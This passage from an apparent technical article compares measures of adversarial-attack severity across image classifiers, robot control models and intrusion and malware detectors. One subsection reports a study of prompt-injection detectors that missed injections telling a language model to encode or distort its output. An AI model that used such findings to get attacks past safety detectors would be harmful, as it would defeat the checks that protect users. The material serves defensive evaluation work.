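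An attacker can aim for worse mistakes. Jeanneret's group built a version of PGD that tries to move the prediction out of a whole branch of the tree. On the photographs where this attack succeeded, the average mistake severity was 0.86 to 1.67 higher than under ordinary PGD, depending on the chosen level. However, it lowered accuracy less, so which attack is stronger depends on which measure of severity the tester uses.

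The two measures can also give conflicting results for a defence. The researchers trained another network to recognise broad categories first and species later. Under PGD, its average mistake severity was 3.01, better than the first network's 3.25. But its accuracy fell by more than the first network's, dropping 21.96 points from 34.11% to 12.15%, even though it was more accurate both before and under attack.

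The average mistake measures harm only if whoever builds the class tree has arranged the classes by harm. Jeanneret and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system that mistakes "robbing" for "running", but a tree based on body movements might put those two actions close together. In a tree based on biological descent, confusing the edible Caesar's mushroom with the deadly death cap would count as one of the smallest possible mistakes, because they belong to the same genus.

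### Confidence in missed attacks

A detector usually outputs a probability p that an input is an attack and raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold t. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, uses "severity" for how sure a detector is that the attacks it misses are harmless. The study concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction to a language model in a document, email or web page that the model will read. The formula is:

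confidence-based severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

Biswas writes this as S. Unlike the fall in accuracy, it needs no comparison with clean inputs. A larger value is worse. Suppose two detectors with a threshold of 0.5 each miss three attacks out of ten. The first gave the missed attacks probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, for a severity of 0.60. The second gave them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, for a severity of 0.98. Their miss rates are equal, but only the first detector's misses would reach a human reviewer who checks all inputs scored above 0.3.

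Biswas found that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 104 of 150 injections that tried to make a model encode, translate or otherwise distort its output. Their severities were 0.993 and 0.998, respectively.

Most of that severity comes from the thresholds. A missed attack must have a probability below t, so the severity can't be lower than 1 − t. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.004 for Prompt-Guard-2, so the severities had to be at least 0.972 and 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports the threshold beside each result. The average probability on missed attacks was about 0.007 for ProtectAI-v2, a quarter of its threshold, and 0.002 for Prompt-Guard-2, half of its threshold. Relative to its threshold, ProtectAI-v2 was therefore more confident in its errors, although its published severity is lower.

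The measure also varied little between tests. Wherever at least ten attacks got through, the three detectors had severities between 0.990 and 0.999, while their miss rates ranged from 0.08 to 0.97. The high severities show that a reviewer who looks only at uncertain cases will not catch these misses, but they are little help in ranking the detectors.

A detector's confidence when it misses an attack is also different from the damage the attack does. When Biswas ran the injections against a small Qwen language model, 38% of the ones ProtectAI-v2 had missed succeeded, compared with 46% of the ones it had caught. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that the detector missed mainly weak or mainly strong attacks.

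### An audit with planted examples

Severity also has a distance-based meaning in a different kind of test. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for a defence's weakest points by planting examples, called canaries, in its training data. The auditor picks training images that probably lie close to a boundary between classes, gives each one the most plausible wrong label, and trains the defended model on the altered set. For each canary whose wrong label the model has learned, the auditor then searches for a small change that makes the model return to the original label.

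The recovery radius is the size of the smallest successful change. A smaller radius means a more severe failure, as with the distance that Bastani's group use. Jung and Szyller report severity separately from coverage, the share of learned canaries that the auditor can recover within the budget, because the two measures can rank sets of canaries differently. In one comparison, canaries chosen at random had a smaller average radius (3.97/255) than canaries chosen near a boundary (5.11/255), but the auditor recovered only 54% of the random canaries, compared with 64% of those near a boundary.

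Canaries were much easier to flip than ordinary images. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training and 1% canaries, a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified test images at a budget of 8/255. The auditor recovered 91.10% of the learned canaries at the same budget and 61.13% at half that budget. Using another defence, TRADES, Jung and Szyller moved the canaries closer to the boundary and retrained the network twice. The average recovery radius shrank from 5.28/255 to 4.27/255, while accuracy on ordinary test images, both clean and under attack, stayed roughly the same.

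These results are harder to interpret than a fall in accuracy. A canary starts with a false label, so a successful recovery changes the model's answer from wrong to right, which the table of gains and losses would count as a gain. The planted label may also be easy to overturn because the training set contains similar images with correct labels. The audit finds where a defended model's predictions are fragile, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could make the model misclassify an ordinary input that it had classified correctly.

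### When success has already reached zero

The fall in accuracy can't grow any further once an attack makes a model get everything wrong. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) reached this limit in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, which tested models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One model, RD-VLA, completed 89.2% of tasks with clean images and none under PGD, whether the budget was 4/255 or 8/255. The fall was 89.2 points at both budgets, so readers can't tell from it whether the smaller budget was barely enough to make every task fail or far more than enough.

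Trinh and colleagues therefore compared the robot's movements with and without the attack. At each step, the model outputs an action a, a list of seven numbers that control the arm and its gripper. The main measure is:

action deviation = average over steps of ‖a under attack − a when clean‖

where the bars denote the straight-line distance between the two lists. The average was 1.510 at the smaller budget and 1.536 at the larger. The largest deviation in an episode and the total drift of the gripper also barely changed. Trinh and colleagues conclude that 4/255 was already well past the point of collapse.

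For another of their models, DeepThinkVLA, the task success rate was still informative, falling from 93.0% to 75.5% at the smaller budget and to 49.8% at the larger. Action deviation is most useful when success has reached zero. It can mislead elsewhere, because a robot may complete a task by a different route. Deviations also accumulate, because once an attack has pushed the arm off course, the camera records a different scene and the model would choose different actions even if the attack stopped.

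### The measures compared

| Measure | Formula | Worse when | What it adds to the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial frequency (Bastani and colleagues) | Share of inputs with ρ ≤ ε | Larger | Unstable predictions on inputs that were already wrong |
| Adversarial severity (Bastani and colleagues) | Average ρ over inputs with ρ ≤ ε | Smaller | How small a change is enough on vulnerable inputs |
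| Adversarial severity without the condition (Buzhinsky and colleagues) | Average ρ over all inputs | Smaller | Average distance to a changed prediction, with no fixed budget |
| Average mistake (Jeanneret and colleagues) | Average height of the shared branch point over misclassified inputs | Larger | How far the wrong label is from the right one |
| Confidence-based severity (Biswas) | Average of 1 − p over missed attacks | Larger | How sure the detector is that missed attacks are harmless |
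| Mean recovery radius (Jung and Szyller) | Average smallest change that restores a canary's original label | Smaller | How easily an attacker can overturn a label planted in training |
| Action deviation (Trinh and colleagues) | Average of ‖a under attack − a when clean‖ over steps | Larger | How much behaviour changes, even after success reaches zero |

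## Why severity is inversely related to accuracy, and when the relation fails

From here on, severity again means the fall in accuracy, S = A0 − A1. For one model on one test set, clean accuracy (A0) is fixed, so each additional point of accuracy under attack (A1) lowers S by one point. If A0 is 0.90, an attack that leaves the model with an accuracy of 0.62 has a severity of 0.28, and one that leaves it with 0.63 has a severity of 0.27.

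For a fixed A0, the graph of S against A1 is a straight line with a slope of −1. The graph of the relative fall against A1 is also a straight line, with a slope of −1/A0. This inverse relation differs from inverse proportion, in which halving A1 would always double S. With A0 at 0.90, for example, halving A1 from 0.80 to 0.40 raises S from 0.10 to 0.50, a fivefold increase.

Severity is inversely related to accuracy under attack (A1), but it rises with clean accuracy (A0). If two models have the same A1, the one with the higher A0 has the larger severity. This makes no difference while A0 stays fixed, but it can mislead anyone who compares models.

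Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the relation in terms of errors:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or 1 − A0. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can move across a decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two, or 1 minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is therefore A0 minus robust accuracy, which is the severity of the best possible attack. Since A1 is an upper bound on robust accuracy, a measured S can't be larger than the boundary error. For the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group that Croce and Hein attacked, natural error is 12.86%, boundary error is at least 43.10%, and robust error is at least 55.96%.

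### Two models

Suppose the same attack lowers the accuracy of model P from 0.95 to 0.60 and that of model Q from 0.70 to 0.50.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Absolute fall | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Relative fall | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| Error under attack | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Out of 1,000 inputs, P gets 250 more right than Q without an attack and 100 more right under attack, even though Q looks more robust by both the absolute and the relative fall in accuracy.

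P has the smaller absolute fall only if

A0(P) − A1(P) < A0(Q) − A1(Q)

which rearranges to

A1(P) − A1(Q) > A0(P) − A0(Q)

P has the smaller fall only if its lead over Q is larger under attack than on clean inputs. P leads by 25 points on clean inputs but by only 10 under attack. To have the smaller fall, it would need an accuracy above 0.75 under attack. The condition for the relative fall compares ratios instead of differences, so P would need more than 0.50 × 0.95/0.70, or about 0.679. If P scored between 0.679 and 0.75 under attack, it would have the smaller relative fall but the larger absolute fall.

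Two networks in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) fall into that middle range. Both had adversarial training on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. An attack lowered the accuracy of DenseNet-161 from 76.26% to 54.24% and that of VGG-16-BN from 66.46% to 45.76%. DenseNet-161 has the larger absolute fall, 22.02 points against 20.70, but the smaller relative fall, 0.289 against 0.311. It is also considerably more accurate than VGG-16-BN both with and without the attack.

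A full reversal, in which both the absolute and the relative fall favour the worse model, also occurs in practice. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of 21 defended ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images, clean and under AutoAttack. One version of Swin-L went from 79.6% to 55.5%, and a smaller network, ConvNeXt-S, went from 75.0% to 53.6%. Swin-L is more accurate both clean and under attack, but its absolute fall is 24.1 points against 21.4, and its relative fall is 0.303 against 0.285. Its lead under attack is only 19 images, so another sample might have put ConvNeXt-S ahead there.

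In 15 of the 210 pairs formed by these 21 classifiers, the model with the higher accuracy both with and without the attack also has the larger absolute fall. Pairs like P and Q, with very different clean accuracies, are more likely when the models differ more in design and training. The same reversal appears among intrusion detectors.

### Ceiling, floor and the constant classifier

Severity can't exceed clean accuracy, because accuracy can't fall below zero. This ceiling makes inaccurate models look more robust. The species classifier that Jeanneret's group attacked got only 29.64% of clean photographs right, so its fall of 18.57 points looks small next to the 41.5 points that Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost under PGD with full access to the network. But the species classifier lost a larger share of its original accuracy, 63% compared with 48%. The tests used different images, so we can't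 use these figures to rank the networks, but they show how much a low starting point limits the absolute fall.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a severity of zero, because altering an input cannot change its answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between "positive" and "negative" at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on clean inputs. But every input lies within ε of a switch, so an attacker who can move each number by ε can make this classifier wrong every time, which gives it a severity of 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack.

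In this task the constant classifier also has the higher accuracy under attack, 0.5 against 0 for the classifier that has learned the rule. A tester who looked only at attacked inputs would prefer the constant classifier too, although it has learned nothing. The other classifier scores higher only on clean accuracy.

A developer who trained a model only to minimise severity could therefore end up with a constant classifier. TRADES, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on their analysis, guards against this by minimising a weighted sum of two terms. The first penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises changes in the output when the input moves within the budget. The developer chooses the weights. In the example, putting nearly all the weight on the first term gives the classifier that follows every switch, and putting nearly all of it on the second gives the constant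 one.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, warn that real models can also gain robustness simply by mostly predicting the majority class. They studied classifiers made of many decision trees, for which a solver can determine exactly whether any allowed change to an input alters the answer. A small fall in accuracy therefore can't be due to a weak attack.

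The results of Gerlach's group on Adult, a dataset of census records, show that a model with zero severity can be less accurate than one with a higher severity. A standard gradient-boosted model, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, had a median accuracy of 0.81 both with and without attack. A standard random forest fell from 0.85 to 0.84, so its severity was higher even though it was more accurate in both conditions. A defended model called Robust Boost scored 0.85 in both, so its severity was also zero, to two decimal places. The gradient-boosted model may not have relied on predicting the majority class, but its severity alone couldn't distinguish it from the more accurate Robust Boost.

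Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, like the robot's task success under PGD. When accuracy under attack is zero, S equals the clean accuracy A0, so if several models fail completely, the one with the highest clean accuracy has the largest severity. The relative fall is 1 for all of them.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and came close to this floor. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which is one minus the relative fall. This ratio averaged 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03) under AutoAttack and 0.20 (standard deviation 0.11) under a milder test that combined FGSM and PGD. They used the milder test for their main results because AutoAttack left too little accuracy to compare. The choice affected the models'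 ranking, since the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### The fall or the level

Error under attack, 1 − A1, avoids the reversal between P and Q because it always ranks models in the same order as accuracy under attack. However, it includes the errors a model made before the attack, 0.05 for P and 0.30 for Q. A model whose accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.60 would have the same error under attack as P, although the attack barely affected it.

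The main reason to report the fall in accuracy is that it separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary mistakes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) shows why this can matter, using ordinary image damage instead of attacks. The study applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths called "severity" levels. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), scores each network on its error on damaged images and on the rise in error from clean to damaged images, which equals the fall in accuracy. Both scores are relative to those of AlexNet, a 2012 network, which are set at 100.

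ResNet-50, a later network, had a lower error score than AlexNet on damaged images, at 76.7. But its clean error was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and damage raised the error of both networks by about the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they did better on all images. The error score alone does not show this. Djilani's group prefer success rates to robust accuracy for a similar reason.

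The level of accuracy matters more to someone who has to use the model. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, chosen at random, the model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × A0 + q × A1 = A0 − qS

Severity is thus the rate at which overall accuracy falls from its clean value as the fraction of attacked inputs, q, rises. Overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35q for P and 0.70 − 0.20q for Q. P is more accurate for every q from 0 to 1, so Q's lower severity never benefits the user.

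The accuracy of a third model, R, falls from 0.80 to 0.65 under attack. R has a smaller fall than P and a higher accuracy under attack, but a lower clean accuracy, so it is better than P only if the attacker alters more than three quarters of the inputs. R might suit a spam filter whose senders nearly all try to evade it, while P would be better for an image search service that is rarely attacked. Choosing between them requires clean accuracy and either the fall or the error under attack.

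*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended image classifiers with undefended ones. It plots each defended model by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, because Bunzel argues that combining the two into a single score hides information. With clean accuracy on the horizontal axis, models with the same absolute fall lie on a diagonal line, those with the same relative fall on a line through the origin, and those with the same error under attack on a horizontal line. Two models on the same line can still differ widely in clean accuracy.

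### Are more accurate models more fragile?

An early large comparison suggested that more accurate networks are less robust. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks, ranging in accuracy from AlexNet at 56.9% to NASNet at 82.7%. They left out images that a network already misclassified and searched for the smallest change to each remaining image that would make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. The main attacks succeeded on nearly every image, reducing every network's accuracy to near zero. The fall in accuracy would therefore have nearly equalled clean accuracy, so the group compared the sizes of the changes instead.

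Among six networks that offered the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the average L∞ change followed a simple curve:

distance = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The curve gives a change of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, so the change needed to fool the more accurate network was less than a third as large. The trend also appeared on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so it was not just a result of testing the networks on different images.

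The curve is weaker evidence about accuracy in general, because it describes only the six best networks. Accuracy did not determine how easily the others were fooled. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool, but a small MobileNet with a similar accuracy, 59.1%, was among the easiest. Su and colleagues found that a network's architecture mattered more than its size. The networks also took images of different sizes, so some of the differences may reflect the effect of resolution that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found.

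Theorists also disagreed about whether accuracy and robustness must conflict. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a setting in 2018 in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. A related explanation is that some patterns in an image help to predict its class but change easily under small alterations. A network that uses these patterns gains clean accuracy but becomes easier to attack.

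*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) describes the opposing argument, that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. If inputs from different classes always differ by more than 2ε, a classifier can place its boundaries midway between classes, and no change of size ε will move an input across. The task with alternating labels is so hard because its classes touch. Researchers measured the distances between classes in several image collections and found them large enough for typical values of ε. These measurements establish only that an accurate and robust classifier could exist for those images. Training may still fail to find it, especially with limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* proves, for a simplified linear problem without noise, that training with additional unlabelled data can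 remove the conflict.

In more recent comparisons, accurate models have not generally been more fragile. Among the 326 models that Hesse and colleagues tested, those with higher clean accuracy tended to keep a larger share of it under attack, so their relative fall was smaller. The correlation was also positive under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues attribute some earlier contradictory findings to smaller and older sets of models.

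The way a model gains accuracy also seems to matter. Hesse's group compared 25 standard models with versions that first learned from unlabelled images. Average accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.84 and the retained share rose from 0.16 to 0.24, although the gain in retained share disappeared under AutoAttack. When transformers, a type of network, were trained on a larger labelled dataset, their accuracy also rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but their retained share fell from 0.21 to 0.17. The statistical evidence for that fall is weak.

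Among defended models, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack tend to rise together. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied most closely had clean accuracies of 71.0%, 74.7%, 78.8% and 79.7%, and under AutoAttack their accuracy fell by 28.8, 25.0, 18.7 and 17.4 points respectively. Bunzel found that the ten most robust of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. These results don't establish that accuracy itself makes a model robust, because the two most accurate of Reznik's four networks are also much larger than the others, and better training methods can improve both scores at once.

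The relation between accuracy and fragility can also depend on the size of the perturbation budget. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' scores on many vision benchmarks with their robust accuracy at three budgets, and some of the correlations changed considerably as the budget grew. A finding that accurate models are more fragile, or less fragile, therefore applies to the budgets tested.

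Making a particular network more robust can still lower its clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes this trade-off in adversarial training as hard to handle. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, the size of the drop depended on the budget used in training. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an accuracy of 79.00% on clean images and 45.92% under an attack with a budget of 0.25. Adversarial training at that budget raised accuracy under attack to 73.60% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.28%. Clean accuracy fell to 74.30% at a training budget of 1 and to 69.88% at a budget of 3.

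## Severity for detectors: which performance measure falls

A malware or intrusion detector classifies inputs as malicious or benign. An attacker trying to evade it alters malicious files or traffic and usually leaves benign inputs alone. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on detectors that monitor the network linking a car's electronic control units. Because the benign traffic stays the same, each detector raises the same false alarms with and without the attack, so they mainly report recall, the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags.

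Plain accuracy covers both classes. If m is the malicious share of the test set, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, then

accuracy = m × recall + (1 − m) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

When only malicious inputs change, the second term is the same before and under attack and cancels out:

fall in accuracy = m × fall in recall

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs that the detector correctly lets through. Each class gets half the weight, whatever its size, so

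fall in balanced accuracy = ½ × fall in recall

Suppose a test set has 100 malicious flows and 900 benign ones. A detector flags 95 of the malicious flows and 9 of the benign ones. After an attack, it flags 40 of the malicious flows.

| Measure | Clean | Under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.970 | 0.695 | 0.275 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.962 | 0.750 | 0.212 |
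| Precision | 0.913 | 0.816 | 0.097 |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.055 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. The attacker got 55 more flows past the detector, but accuracy fell by only 5.5 points.

### How much accuracy can miss

In the office-network data that Vitorino and colleagues used, 77% of the flows are benign. They warn that accuracy could stay as high as 77% even if every altered flow evaded detection, so they measured accuracy on the malicious flows alone. By that measure, their random forest fell 33 points in the first round of attack. On the whole test set, it would have fallen less than 8 points. Their other dataset, from internet-connected devices, is only 46% benign, so missing every attack could lower accuracy on the whole test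 set by up to 54 points, compared with 23 for the office network.

Even accuracy on malicious flows can differ from recall, because these classifiers also label the type of attack. A malicious flow labelled as the wrong type of attack lowers accuracy but still sets off an alarm. When Vitorino's group let the altered flows end up in any wrong class, including other types of attack, accuracy on malicious flows fell by about 99 points.

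*Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) points out that when 90% of the data is benign, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy without detecting any attacks. It proposes balanced accuracy instead but calls it "attack accuracy", which is easy to confuse with accuracy under attack.

The problem is worse when malicious inputs are very rare. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on about 122,000 releases uploaded to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. About 0.3% were malicious. Two versions of their detector had accuracies of 98.92% and 98.83%, but one found 68% of the malicious releases and the other 41%.

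Precision is a poor substitute for recall. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, judged an attack mainly by the fall in precision, from 75.65% to 53.96% for a decision tree. They wrote that they chose precision because it measures the true positive rate, but the true positive rate is recall. In the example above, the fall in precision is less than a fifth of the fall in recall.

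The dilution formulas no longer hold if the attacker also alters benign inputs, for instance to bury the operators in false alarms. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested both kinds of attack on car networks. The fall in accuracy then has two parts:

fall in accuracy = m × fall in recall + (1 − m) × rise in false-alarm rate

In Hossain and Moriano's data, only 3.2% of messages are malicious, so a rise of about 3.3 points in the false-alarm rate would lower accuracy as much as missing every malicious message. They therefore report separate attack success rates for causing false alarms and for hiding malicious messages. All five models largely resisted the attempts to cause false alarms but missed many more malicious messages.

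Recall has to be measured on the same inputs before and under attack. In one test by Longari and colleagues, the recall of four detectors rose by 12 to 17 points under alterations built against another detector. They suggest that altering a message without full knowledge of the detector can make the message more conspicuous. But the average alteration was below 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recall of the detector it was built against did not change. A mismatch between the clean and altered test inputs seems a more likely explanation.

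### Fifteen detectors under the same attacks

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared fifteen intrusion detectors on NetFlow records, which summarise network connections. About 82% of the flows were benign, and the rest covered twenty types of attack. Alatawi altered the malicious flows with eight methods: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, JSMA (which changes the most influential features), and two query attacks, ZOO and HopSkipJump. All eight targeted one neural network, and Alatawi then tested the altered flows on the other fourteen detectors. Those fourteen therefore faced a transfer attack, which is usually a weaker test than a direct one. The methods changed the recorded features rather than the packets, so some of the altered flows may be impossible to send.

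The table gives each measure on the clean test set, then on the test set with altered flows.

| Detector | Recall | Fall | Balanced accuracy | Fall | Macro-F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) | 0.97 → 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Neural network that the attacks targeted | 0.92 → 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.95 → 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.14 |
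| Random forest | 0.97 → 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.13 |
| CatBoost | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Extra trees | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.11 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 → 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.09 |
| AdaBoost | 0.93 → 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.93 → 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.04 |
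| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 → 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.05 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Linear classifier (SGD) | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.76 → 0.77 | −0.01 |
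| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 0.43 → 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.87 → 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.06 |

Apart from rounding, balanced accuracy falls half as much as recall in every row, as the formula implies when benign flows stay unchanged.

These falls understate the damage to the altered flows. Alatawi kept the 230,879 original malicious flows in the test set and added 205,224 altered ones, which make up 47% of the malicious total. Hence

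recall on the mixed set = 0.53 × clean recall + 0.47 × recall on altered flows

and the published fall in recall is only 47% of the fall on altered flows. The average recall of 0.67 on the mixed set corresponds to about 0.44 on the altered flows alone, less than half the altered flows detected. The calculation also helps with an inconsistency in the paper, which gives the average attack success rate as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the main text. A recall of 0.44 fits the 0.56.

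*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also uses a mixed test set, adding altered versions of the malicious files to the clean test set and leaving the benign files unchanged. If every malicious file has one altered version, recall falls half as much on the mixed set as on the altered files alone.

### The smallest fall and the best detector

Under attack, the balanced accuracy of naive Bayes falls by only 0.03, from 0.70 to 0.67, while that of the random forest falls by 0.16 but is still higher, at 0.82. Guessing gives 0.5, so naive Bayes was only 0.20 better than guessing before the attack. Its recall and balanced accuracy imply that it flags about 14% of benign flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest.

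Part of the random forest's lead comes from the unaltered flows in the test set. It detects about 29% of the altered flows, while naive Bayes detects about 41%. But naive Bayes also raises many more false alarms, so with only the altered flows counted as attacks, both would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.64. The multilayer perceptron is a clearer counterexample, because it loses twice as much balanced accuracy as naive Bayes but detects about 68% of altered flows and flags only 1% or 2% of benign ones.

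Montaruli's group found an even starker case among detectors of malicious Python packages. They rewrote the malicious code so that it looked different but did the same thing, for example by encoding web addresses or splitting up commands, and then measured recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall under attack | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
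| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% | 5.63 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% | 64.54 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% | 78.44 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% | 70.97 | 0.74 |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% | 8.83 | 0.09 |

GuardDog, a rule-based tool, has the smallest absolute fall but is by far the worst detector, because it missed over 93% of the malicious packages before anyone altered them. In this case, the relative fall reveals the weakness.

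Attack success rates raise a similar problem, because they can include malware that the detector missed before the attack. *More Is Never Less* (2026) counts only malware that the detector flagged before the attacker altered it, and uses the F1 score to account for malware the detector already missed. Alatawi divides by all altered flows instead. This gives a success rate of about 0.59 against naive Bayes, but naive Bayes missed 46% of malicious flows before they were altered. Counting only flagged malware excludes these earlier misses, although the rate becomes unstable when a detector flags few files.

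### When macro-F1 barely moves

QDA has the largest fall in recall of the fifteen detectors (0.36) but the fifth smallest fall in macro-F1 (0.03). A ranking by the fall in macro-F1 would place it ahead of the multilayer perceptron.

Part of the reason is that QDA already performed poorly, flagging about 65% of benign flows, which holds its clean macro-F1 down to 0.46. The rest is that Alatawi added the altered flows to the original test set, nearly doubling the number of malicious flows. QDA missed a larger share of them, but the number it flagged correctly still rose from about 224,000 to 266,000, while its false alarms stayed at about 674,000. Its precision on the malicious class therefore rose from 25% to 28%, which offset most of the lost recall in that class's F1. On the benign and altered flows alone, QDA's macro-F1 would be about 0.28, a fall of 0.18.

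The same effect explains how the linear classifier's macro-F1 could rise by 0.01 while its recall fell by 0.09. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the relative fall in F1 as its performance drop rate and treats a negative value as a sign that performance held or improved. This interpretation is safer in the paper's tests, which replace clean samples with altered ones of the same class. On a mixed test set, a negative value can result from the extra malicious inputs alone.

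### The Robustness Index

To compare detectors by a single score, Alatawi proposes the Robustness Index:

Robustness Index = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are computed on the test set with altered flows. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Alatawi recommends reporting it alongside its three components. The fifteen detectors average 0.68, and LightGBM scores highest.

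The three components have equal weights, but they overlap. The attack success rate is one minus recall on altered flows, and that recall also affects balanced accuracy and macro-F1. One more percentage point of evasion lowers the sum in the numerator by a full point through the success rate and another 0.24 through balanced accuracy, while one more point of false alarms lowers it by 0.5 through balanced accuracy. Leaving macro-F1 aside, the index weights a point of evasion about two and a half times as heavily as a point of false alarms. In this test set, a point of evasion is about 2,050 missed flows and a point of false alarms is about 10,370 needless alerts. Whether this weighting is sensible depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how many alerts the staff can check.

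A useless detector can also score fairly well on the index. One that flagged every flow would score 0.58, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, a macro-F1 of 0.23 and an attack success rate of 0. From the published figures, naive Bayes scores about 0.59, LDA 0.54 and QDA 0.37.

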